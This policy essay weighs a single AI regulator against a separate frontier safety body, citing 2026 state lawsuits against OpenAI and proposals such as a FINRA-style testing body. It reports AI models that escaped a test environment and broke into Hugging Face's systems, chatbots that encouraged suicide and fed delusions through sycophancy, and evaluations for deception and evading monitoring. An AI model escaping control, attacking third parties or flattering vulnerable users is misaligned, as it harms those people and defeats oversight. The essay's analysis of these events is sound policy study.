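# Should One Regulator Cover Both Consumer Harms and Frontier AI Safety?

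## Two kinds of harm and the work of regulating each

Governments have two main reasons to regulate companies that build AI. AI products can injure the people who use them, and the most capable models could do damage on a much larger scale, such as by helping someone attack a power grid or by acting outside human control. Some proposals would give both problems to one combined regulator. Others would leave injuries to users to the officials who already enforce consumer law and create a separate frontier body for the larger-scale dangers.

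Consumer harm is injury to people who use an AI product or are directly affected by it. It includes deception, fraud, loss of privacy and psychological damage. Frontier risk is the danger of severe, large-scale harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used in training, by cost or by the developer's revenue. The harm could come from misuse, such as using a model to develop a weapon, or from loss of human control, when a model acts in ways that its developer did not intend and cannot readily stop.

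OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, ran into both in 2026.

### The ChatGPT suits and the Hugging Face incident

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and usually the main enforcer of its consumer law. The eight had coordinated, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports large identical passages in their complaints. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by assuring them that its products were safe when they were not. They cite conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged suicide or violence, or did too little to discourage it, gave dangerous medical advice and fed paranoid delusions. They also accuse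 the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

OpenAI answered, in a statement in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, that it has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. Part of the dispute may depend on dates, because the company released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August and, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, every allegation may concern events before then. The states doubt that the newer version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

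The Hugging Face incident was a different kind of harm. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21 (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

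No customer complaint could have raised the alarm about this incident, because the research model had no customers, OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or products, and the victim was another AI company. The damage was modest compared with the disasters people associate with frontier risk. The incident still belongs in that category because a leading developer lost control of a very capable system and took days to notice.

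### From complaint to penalty

Consumer regulation normally begins after someone is harmed. People complain to an agency or sue, and officials see a pattern. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports that Iowa's case draws on suits by parents who blame ChatGPT for a child's death. Officials often issue a warning next. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) announced on December 10, 2025, that Bird had joined a letter demanding better chatbot safeguards from OpenAI and other developers. Iowa's lawsuit followed ten months later.

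If a warning fails, the agency investigates. It can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, and it then has to persuade a court that the company broke the law. California is using this process for the Hugging Face incident. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena within weeks and sued on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta wants injunctions (orders to stop or change a practice), the return of money that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and a penalty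 of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. No court has yet ruled on the claims or the remedies.

The penalty formula shows that this law was written for wrongs like false advertising. It suits an advertisement that millions of people saw better than it suits a break-in at another company. OpenAI told Bonta's office that during testing it had lost control of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, more than 80 times. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 violations would cost each defendant $200,000. West Virginia's attorney general puts OpenAI's annual revenue above $25 billion. Courts can instead count each misleading statement or each person it reached, which is how consumer penalties grow large. An injunction would still matter far more to OpenAI than the fine.

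The other difficulty is getting information. Bonta's office was requesting it from outside the company, months after the event, and he alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected.

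Many consumer cases end in a settlement. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures. The agreement ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state. A consumer agency works toward this kind of outcome, with money, a changed product and a result that voters can understand.

### From model access to a halt

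Frontier oversight has to start before anyone has been harmed, so regulators begin by examining the model. Testers need access before release, preferably to a version without safeguards, because a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack is little evidence of whether it could carry one out. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards in July for this reason.

Evaluators then give the model tasks that resemble the stages of a real attack, or questions that a weapons-maker would need to answer, and compare its results with those of human experts. They also study whether it deceives the people it works for, evades monitoring, or acts differently when there are signs that it is being tested. This work, called technical safety evaluation, requires people who can build the tests as well as interpret the results.

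Next, reviewers check the developer's safeguards. A dangerous capability may be tolerable if filters block harmful requests, staff monitor how people use the model, and thieves cannot copy the model's files, so reviewers inspect the security and try to get past the filters. Finally, somebody has to decide whether the developer may go ahead, may go ahead on conditions, or must stop.

After July, OpenAI promised stricter network limits, more isolated test environments, tighter access controls and closer monitoring. A frontier regulator might well have imposed the same conditions, but OpenAI chose them itself. Consumer-protection officials came closest to ordering a halt. On August 3, without having done a technical inspection, a coalition of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter calling on it to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that it could run them responsibly. The Iowa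 Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) cites consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes among the laws the company may have broken.

The usual check just before release would also have missed the main model involved in the July incident, because that model was never on sale. The accident happened during safety testing, at the company that knew the model best. A government that wants to run such tests itself has to be able to contain the models it tests.

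| | Consumer regulation | Frontier oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Mostly after people have come to harm | Mostly before release, including during internal testing |
| Evidence | Complaints, chat records, advertising, company documents | The model itself, test results, security arrangements |
| Staff | Lawyers, investigators, economists | Machine-learning engineers, specialists in cyberattack and biology |
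| Secrecy | Largely public, through court filings | Largely confidential, since published details could help attackers |
| Visibility of success | Refunds, fines, a changed product | A disaster that does not happen |

Real agencies do some of the work in both columns. A consumer regulator can write design rules before anyone is hurt, such as a requirement to check users' ages, and a frontier overseer will spend part of its time on incident reports, the notices that tell an authority when a system has caused or nearly caused a specified harm. The difference in the last row is the clearest in practice. Bonta can point to a settlement or a verdict, but an evaluator who persuades a developer to fix a flaw before release may have prevented a catastrophe or nothing at all, and often nobody can tell which.

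### Regulators and safety institutes

Bodies that are not regulators have done much of the world's government testing of frontier models so far. A regulator has the legal power to make or enforce rules, demand documents, impose fines and in some cases forbid a product. A safety institute tests advanced models and does research, usually with none of those powers. The best-known example is Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which built up its work through agreements with developers to give its staff access.

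If such an institute finds that a model could help an amateur make a weapon, it can warn the developer and the government, but it cannot block the release. A company that dislikes the findings can also decline to cooperate next time. But engineers may speak more freely to people who cannot fine their employer. A regulator can compel a company to hand over a model, though it may have nobody on staff who knows how to evaluate it.

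So a government can have good testers without a frontier regulator, or a regulator that borrows an institute's testers. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors who assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). These auditors may have an institute's expertise, but the accord gives nobody a regulator's power to act on their findings.

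### Harms that fit neither box

A fraudster who clones a grandchild's voice to get money out of a pensioner causes a clear consumer injury, and a consumer agency can go after the fraudster. But the pensioner never used the AI product and may never learn which company made it. A technical evaluator could measure before release how readily a model will produce thousands of tailored scams on request, and at a large enough scale the misuse begins to look like a frontier safety problem.

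Sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated intimate images of real people, are hard to classify for a different reason. On January 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta ordered xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to stop the creation and distribution of such images and of child sexual abuse material, after reports about its chatbot Grok (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The order came in the same week that he announced an investigation, so consumer enforcement can move quickly when the harm is obvious. Arizona also opened an investigation. The people in the pictures need not have been customers, and part of the conduct is a crime. The failure was in the model's safeguards, which a frontier evaluator would examine, but nobody would call the result a catastrophe on the scale that frontier law addresses.

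Chatbot-reinforced delusions are the hardest of the three to classify. In late 2025, 42 attorneys general warned AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, their letter cites at least six deaths. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The injury is personal and psychological, so it is a consumer harm, but its cause is how the developer trained and tested the model. Plaintiffs in seven lawsuits from November 2025, summarised in The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*, allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. If they are right, a competent evaluation before release would have protected these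 users better than any penalty afterwards.

The eight attorneys general also address both kinds of harm. Iowa's suit has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents. Arkansas wants the court to halt the testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. The states also want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). A judge who granted that request in a consumer deception case would have to decide what counts as aligned, a question on which specialists disagree.

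### The choice in December 2026

Democrats take control of the US Congress in January 2027 and intend to pass AI safeguards. They will have to consider both kinds of harm at once. The leading proposals concern independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports, while the White House asked Congress in its March legislative framework to protect children, among other aims. A law covering both must say who will enforce it, and AP found no consensus yet on what such a law would contain or whether it should override the states' own rules. Canada faces a similar choice over the remit of a commission. The states are not waiting for Congress. Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, called it "foolish" to wait for a Congress with more than 150 AI bills before it, most of which have not had a committee vote. Texas has sued OpenAI under the state's consumer law (Law360, *Texas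 Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Oregon filed a $2 billion suit on November 17, which *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* (Konnath, 2026) describes as one of a growing number of state cases.

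## The case for one regulator

Congress could settle who enforces an AI law by creating one agency for the whole industry. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) proposed this on December 2 in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. By "regulatory debt" they mean the problems that build up when a government regulates new technology with old laws written for other purposes. They write that laws for a few frontier developers "may be necessary today" but will be "wholly incomplete" for the wider problems those companies cause. Their agency would require safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data, so it would cover both frontier safety and consumer harms such as loss of privacy.

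On February 25, 2026, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator and George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics held a day-long meeting on a "new digital regulator". Many attendees had published designs for one. Lenhart and Ramzanali's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026) lists more than 20 proposals and studies, going back to a 1991 call for a data protection board. One is the 2019 report of the Stigler Committee, an academic group that wanted "a single powerful regulator" for digital platforms.

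The meeting's conclusions treated frontier safety mostly as a subject for further research. In *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) ask whether the proposed regulator should license companies, an idea they take from debates on AI safety, and whether licences or trials could support testing before release. They also ask how it would divide responsibilities with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards. The organisers did not ask anyone to endorse an answer.

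### MacCarthy's digital agency

Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution has argued for a single digital agency since before most of the current AI bills existed. In Brookings' *Regulating Digital Industries* (2023), a discussion of his book of the same name, he describes an agency for search engines, social media, online marketplaces, app stores and advertising technology. It would promote competition, protect privacy and deal with harmful online material without sacrificing free speech. He would start the work at the FTC, then move it to a new agency because the FTC enforces the law across the whole economy and he wants specialists who write rules for one industry. Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chairman who took part in the discussion, would keep the work at the FTC.

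MacCarthy does not want this agency to oversee frontier developers. In *Key functions of a digital regulatory agency* (2026), he would let it supervise AI applications in the industries it regulates but "not regulate providers of general-purpose AI systems". For frontier models, he asked Congress in Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent, as a voluntary testing body. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026), Beier and MacCarthy want compulsory licences for frontier models, based on outside audits of cyberattack, biological and loss-of-control risks, and would leave consumer protection to the states for now.

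MacCarthy has not himself extended his case to a combined AI regulator, but his reasoning about why one agency should hold several goals may still apply to AI.

### The same companies, often the same model

The simplest argument for one regulator is that the two kinds of harm have the same source. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, make a version of it in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They write that the privacy abuses and misinformation of the platform era were "not accidents of technology" but business decisions, and that many of the same firms are now positioned to dominate AI. They want an expert federal agency to set standards of conduct for these firms.

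Some bills distinguish the developer that builds a model from the deployer that offers it to the public. Beier and MacCarthy also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do both, and that even experts can find it hard to separate the model from the software that controls access to it.

If the plaintiffs in the GPT-4o suits are right about the cause, an official investigating the deaths would want many of the same training and testing records as a frontier evaluator. A single regulator could demand those records once, and might use some of the same staff and tests for both jobs. It could also recognize that a company that overrode internal warnings about sycophancy might override warnings about security.

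But the fact that both sets of rules would apply to the same companies does not by itself justify a single regulator. A drug company answers to different officials for its medicines, its taxes and its factory waste, and few people would merge those offices. The overlap in AI is also only partial. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in had no customers, while a chatbot that harms a teenager may come from a small firm using someone else's model. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) says a single central regulator could be "impractical and counterproductive" because hospitals and telecoms networks need different assessments and already have their own overseers.

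MacCarthy similarly worried in 2023 that an agency for everything digital would be too diffuse, so he lists the industries it should cover. A combined AI regulator could stay narrow by covering only the largest developers, but it would then miss many of the companies that consumer law has to reach. The common source of the harms is a better argument for sharing records than for having one regulator, and Congress can order two agencies to share records.

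### Gaps and conflicting orders

Agencies act on the events named in their laws, and some AI failures are not named in any of them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that rules made for one industry still seem to apply only to the events they were written for. A fraud-reporting duty, for example, "fires when there is fraud, not when a model fails". If someone uses voice cloning to defraud a pensioner, the bank may have to report the theft, but no one has to tell a model evaluator that the developer's filters let the request through. If the pensioner hangs up in time, there may be no report. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* argues more broadly that piecemeal oversight by existing agencies "should not be confused with establishing a national policy".

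Separate authorities can also give a company conflicting orders. If a court grants Arkansas's request to halt OpenAI's testing of advanced models, a frontier regulator could still order some of those tests because they reveal which safeguards a model needs.

A recent dispute over government powers supports the case for one regulator less than it appears to. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, it lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Beier and MacCarthy fear that such a power, operating "in parallel to AI governance", would undermine any new licensing law. A company might meet every condition of its licence and still have to withdraw the model. That is a defect, but the dispute was not between a consumer agency and a safety agency, and a combined regulator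 would not have prevented it unless Congress had also restricted the Commerce Department's power.

Some supporters of a digital regulator doubt that one agency could close the gaps alone. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that has campaigned for such a regulator since 2019, says in its *Digital Regulator Proposal Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) that "no single agency, however well-equipped" can monitor the whole sector. It wants other federal agencies and the states to keep their powers in case the new regulator is idle or abusive. This is sensible because overlapping agencies are good at catching what one of them misses, but they also issue conflicting orders. Giving one regulator exclusive powers would remove those conflicts but leave nobody else able to step in if it overlooked a harm.

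Existing regulators can also do better than the gap argument implies. In the study of 20 jurisdictions, four financial-sector documents contained 15 of the 55 enforceable provisions in official guidance and similar "soft law". The financial regulators already had powers over the firms and a working incident-reporting system, with a named recipient and a deadline. A legislature could add model failures to such a system without creating a new agency.

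Someone would still have to look for gaps between the agencies. Tom Barrett, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced a bill on October 9, 2026 to create a Cabinet-level White House office to coordinate AI policy. He modelled it on the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Barrett Introduces Bill to Create Federal AI Oversight Office*. Such an office could spot a gap and assign it to someone. It could not make Arkansas drop its request, but neither could a combined federal regulator unless Congress overrode state law.

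### Who settles a conflict between goals

MacCarthy's main argument concerns decisions in which two legitimate goals conflict. His example in Brookings' *Congress eyes establishing a digital regulator* (2023) is data portability, the right to move your records from one company to another. Portability gives people control over their information and helps new companies compete, but a person's emails and contacts also contain information about other people. European privacy regulators allowed users to transfer these records without everyone's consent, but barred the receiving company from using the other people's data for profiling or marketing. A competition regulator might want to allow those uses, since the contacts are the obvious place for a new company to start looking for customers.

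MacCarthy writes that "someone must make a balancing judgment" and that giving the two goals to separate agencies is "a recipe for policy incoherence". Each agency can defend its own decision while nobody has to answer for the combined result.

Monitoring users for misuse creates a similar conflict in AI. Someone planning a cyberattack can split the work into many harmless-looking requests, so a developer that wants to catch the plan has to keep conversations and connect them. A privacy regulator would normally want the company to keep less and delete it sooner, particularly when people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages. A combined regulator could decide how long a company may keep chats, which ones its staff may read and when the company must call the police. The public would also know which regulator to hold responsible if the rule let an attacker through or exposed private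 conversations.

Britain has tried coordination instead. Its regulators for privacy, competition and online safety meet in a forum that has no statutory power over them. *Democratic Oversight*, MacCarthy's discussion of how to design a digital regulator, argues that such a forum is unlikely to reach balanced results if conflicts are "commonplace, rather than rare", because it has "no common decision maker". It therefore matters how often consumer protection and frontier safety conflict, and nobody seems to have counted. Misuse monitoring is a permanent source of conflict. Disclosure is probably another, since telling users about a flaw also tells attackers. There are few others, and MacCarthy's own examples come from competition policy, where conflicts are much more frequent.

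Congress could handle a short list of conflicts by writing the balance into law, or by saying which agency prevails on which question. MacCarthy argues that even with instructions to balance goals, some institution must still judge each case. That is true, but the institution could be the privacy regulator with a duty to consult the frontier body, or the reverse. A merger also has a drawback, because the chair of a single agency may settle a dispute about chat records before anyone outside knows of it. When two agencies disagree, the public can hear both sides.

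A merged regulator would still need to coordinate with other agencies. For the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *Designing a New Digital Regulator* (2025), recent civil servants worked through how an imagined new agency would operate. The organisers assumed from the start, as earlier proposals commonly had, that it would have to work with other agencies and weigh competing values.

### Public support and money

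The last argument is political. Voters understand an injured child more easily than a test for weapons knowledge, so an agency that handles both might win support and a budget that technical evaluators could not get on their own. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, from about November 2025, reports that 90% of Americans want Congress to prioritize protecting children from AI harms over tech industry growth. In Britain, 78% want safety checks on AI products before children can use them.

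Some child-safety campaigners already want checks that would cover more than child safety. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares AI models to car seats, which manufacturers have to test before selling. His group backed a California bill that originally would have made developers put their products through a safety audit. Weiss thinks such testing, applied broadly, could also help with weapons risks and loss of control. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's safety online at the London School of Economics, points out that adults are just as vulnerable as children to a flattering chatbot.

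A related argument concerns public trust. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models, based on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy responded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen was previously the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They warn that the public may distrust such a body if it tests only for the dangers that worry AI companies and the security services, and ignores people's concerns about jobs, privacy and inequality. The existing federal testing centre is open to this criticism. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes it as relying on voluntary agreements and concentrating largely on national security.

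The polls measure concern for children, not support for a combined regulator, and a politician can satisfy that concern without funding any cyberattack tests. Transformer itself notes that banning emotionally manipulative chatbots for minors would do little for adults and less for wider risks. Popular proposals can also fail to become law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed even a weakened version of the bill that Weiss's group had backed, saying that it might amount to a ban on children's use of these products. A combined agency could also spend most of its budget on the consumer cases that had helped it win the money.

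Industry fees could also pay for technical work. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) tentatively suggests that AI companies might fund the commission he wants, and the February meeting's organisers list industry fees among the options to study. Fees would make a frontier body less dependent on public enthusiasm, but they would not help with the trust problem. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy do not propose a merger to solve that problem. They accept that a body like the stockbrokers' regulator could work, and want neutral funding for writing its safety standards. An agency covering consumer harms and frontier safety would still leave out jobs and inequality, two of the three concerns they name.

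Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, suggests a way to use the popularity of child safety without merging agencies. He told Transformer that he would ideally like federal rules on transparency and auditing for frontier companies, with risks to children "treated within that larger framework". He worries about "a patchwork of different laws" that target different risks in different ways. He wants one legal framework, which several agencies could enforce. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 plan, as reported in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, puts protections for children in the same package as standards for catastrophic risks, and has NIST write those standards.

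## The case for a separate frontier safety body

Supporters of a separate frontier body would go further than Cantwell and split enforcement as well. One organisation would work only on testing the most capable models, and other officials would deal with injuries to users.

Taylor Owen, the founding director of Canada's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reached a similar view from the consumer side. Owen, who had advised the federal government's AI task force on trust and safety, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research on February 12, 2026 that Canada "does not need sweeping new AI legislation" (*Evidence*, 2026). He said Parliament could instead revive two earlier bills, on online harms and consumer privacy, and amend them to cover AI.

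In a later answer about emergency powers, reproduced on openparliament.ca, Owen said that an online-harms regulator was best suited to oversee most of the AI products people use in daily life. Any emergency powers would be for "a very different set of risks". He thought the two kinds of risk "need to be treated as fundamentally different", and compared the second to systemic risks in health care or finance, which already have their own authorities.

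Owen expected several bodies to share the work, each suited to a type of AI or a sector, though he was partly predicting what governments would do. He did not ask for a frontier safety agency. His testimony supports keeping frontier risks away from the consumer regulator but does not settle who should handle them.

### Acting before harm

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind regards today's AI-driven cyber risks as "warning shots". He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that within 18 months those capabilities, along with graver biological and nuclear threats, could be in open-source models that no government controls. Anyone can copy such a model, so a regulator that waits for complaints cannot recall it. Mark Thomas, who once worked at the White House budget office, has published one of the most detailed designs for a frontier body. In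 *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), he says that these catastrophic risks "demand ex ante intervention", meaning action in advance.

The argument is convincing that a regulator needs the power to act early, but less convincing that this requires a separate agency. Owen also wants risk assessments before consumer products are deployed, so acting early is not unique to frontier safety. Thomas's second reason is that an industry body can write rules faster than a federal agency and hire better engineers. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same freedom over pay and procedure, but says it never has.

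### Secret findings

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can produce dangerous information. If evaluators find a way to make a model design a pathogen, a hostile government would want that method. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in their Council on Foreign Relations article that examining a stockbroker has never produced a national security asset. They expect a body with early access to every leading model to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

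Its staff would therefore need security clearances, and Thomas doubts that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has the "clearance infrastructure" for this. Consumer enforcement, by contrast, depends on openness, because other victims learn from a public lawsuit that they have a case, and other companies take it as a warning.

A secure unit inside a larger agency could still do the secret work. The federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already sits inside NIST, which mostly writes public standards. Even the supporters of a separate body do not think the secret work needs its own agency. Thomas would move CAISI's evaluators out of NIST but keep them in the Commerce Department. Hassabis would have federal agencies and the National Laboratories help with any testing that bears on national security.

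A combined regulator could keep secrets in a secure unit, but it would lose part of its advantage over two agencies. Suppose its evaluators learn before release that a model feeds users' delusions, and its lawyers later sue the developer for calling the model safe. The lawyers would want the test results, and the developer would ask the court for the rest of the file. To protect its secrets, the agency would have to keep the evaluators' records from the lawyers, although shared records were one of the better reasons for putting them in one agency.

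### A narrow mandate and the fight over speech

Thomas rejects the Energy Department as a supervisor because it would see every question "through an energy lens". A consumer agency might have the same problem. Its lawyers would tend to look for misleading claims, but a company may honestly advertise a model that can break into a power grid.

A narrow mandate also makes the head of the agency accountable for frontier safety alone. If a model the agency cleared helps someone shut down a hospital network, the head of a frontier body cannot defend their record by citing a large settlement for injured teenagers.

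Frazier (2026) takes specialisation further in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. He wants several private evaluation bodies, each answering to an existing agency. One for cyberattacks would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set the common thresholds and minimum tests. This plan is weak on loss of control, which has no obvious home department. The Hugging Face incident was both an escape and a hack, so two of Frazier's bodies might each have examined half of it. A frontier body needs a broad enough remit to examine all of such an event.

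One argument for a separate body is that it would keep frontier safety out of partisan conflict over consumer rules. A consumer regulator might set rules for what a chatbot may tell a depressed teenager, or which images need a label. Owen's own programme includes compulsory labels on AI-generated material to protect elections and public debate. Some politicians will call such rules censorship, and a technical agency that had to enforce them could lose one party's trust over a matter unrelated to weapons. Britain's institute dropped bias and free speech from its remit in 2025. Thomas would not let the FTC or the Federal Communications Commission supervise frontier AI, partly because of their "political baggage".

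Separation would remove this source of conflict, but others would remain. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic caused a political fight that did not involve speech. The boundary is also hard to maintain, since Hassabis's list of checks includes watermarks on AI-generated images, which is a content rule.

### The Hassabis proposal

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on July 14, 2026, proposes a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms pay for FINRA and the SEC supervises it. Hassabis published the plan the day after OpenAI's models finished breaking into Hugging Face and a week before the public heard about the break-in. He had spent months building support for it among officials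 and the heads of other labs. He told Axios that the improvised action against Anthropic in June was "a bit of a wake-up call" that showed the need for something sturdier.

The new body would first choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and a threshold on each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it was developed and whether or not its developer let others download it. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

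Developers of frontier models would at first submit them voluntarily for review "up to 30 days before release". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports the period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording seems to set a maximum, so a company could submit a model a week before launch and still comply.

Evaluators would then test what the model could do in cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk areas. When testing agents, they would also look for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. Developers would help write the early tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter.

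Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a developer would have to pass it before deploying a frontier model in the United States. Developers would also work with the body on serious flaws found after release. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

Hassabis gives no date for making voluntary testing compulsory and does not say who would decide that the process had worked. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected to this. According to Kahn, Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, with independent audits.

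A review before release would also miss models like the one behind the July break-in. Thomas would therefore require models that developers use only internally to pass the tests too, and would audit developers from the choice of training data onward. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a government agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

### The White House plan

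Three days after Hassabis published, Eastland and Cook reported in Bloomberg that the Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, they wrote. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet reviewed it. Banks wanted protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and AI companies wanted predictable rules after the events of June. It was still unclear which tests the regulator would use, who would fund it and exactly what the SEC would do.

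The idea had unusually wide support in the industry. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed Hassabis's version, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent opponent of regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

By September the plan was in trouble. Under the Treasury's version, the body would now report to a Treasury official, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. On September 14 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But Bessent told a House committee that legal liability was the best way to guarantee safety, and that the large labs must not be allowed "regulatory capture", or control over their own regulator, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions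 for AI labs*. Some people had expected Bessent to become the White House's AI czar, but Trump ruled that out on September 25, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*.

The administration instead chose the voluntary accord with the companies, and then a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4 (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The task force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and the federal government's role (Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). It will also recommend better responses to incidents under existing legal powers. Its leaders include the FTC chairman and the Pentagon's chief technology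 officer, so consumer and security officials will write the report together.

The administration does not seem to have formally dropped the FINRA-style plan, and Clayton's group could revive it. Hassabis had wanted the body running "before year-end", which now looks unlikely. MeriTalk reported in October that senators had left for their pre-election recess without advancing a broad AI package. Some bills would give frontier work to Commerce, the National Security Agency or Homeland Security. All of this is weak evidence against a narrow mandate, because Trump objected to more regulation of any kind.

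Even if the plan comes back, the body might not stay as private as its supporters hope. Frazier describes how Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves in 1934, then greatly expanded the SEC's power over them in 1975. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An order to keep a model off the market could damage a company much as expulsion would, so although the private body would do the testing, a government agency would probably need to make or review that decision.

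### Who pays the evaluators

Thomas puts the cost of a first-rate AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so a staff of 100 evaluators would cost $100 million a year, not counting rented computers. Congress does not pay civil servants salaries that high, which is the main reason for using the industry's money.

FINRA's record gives some cause for worry. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that FINRA favours the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. A former head of enforcement there says that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labelled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in the matter.

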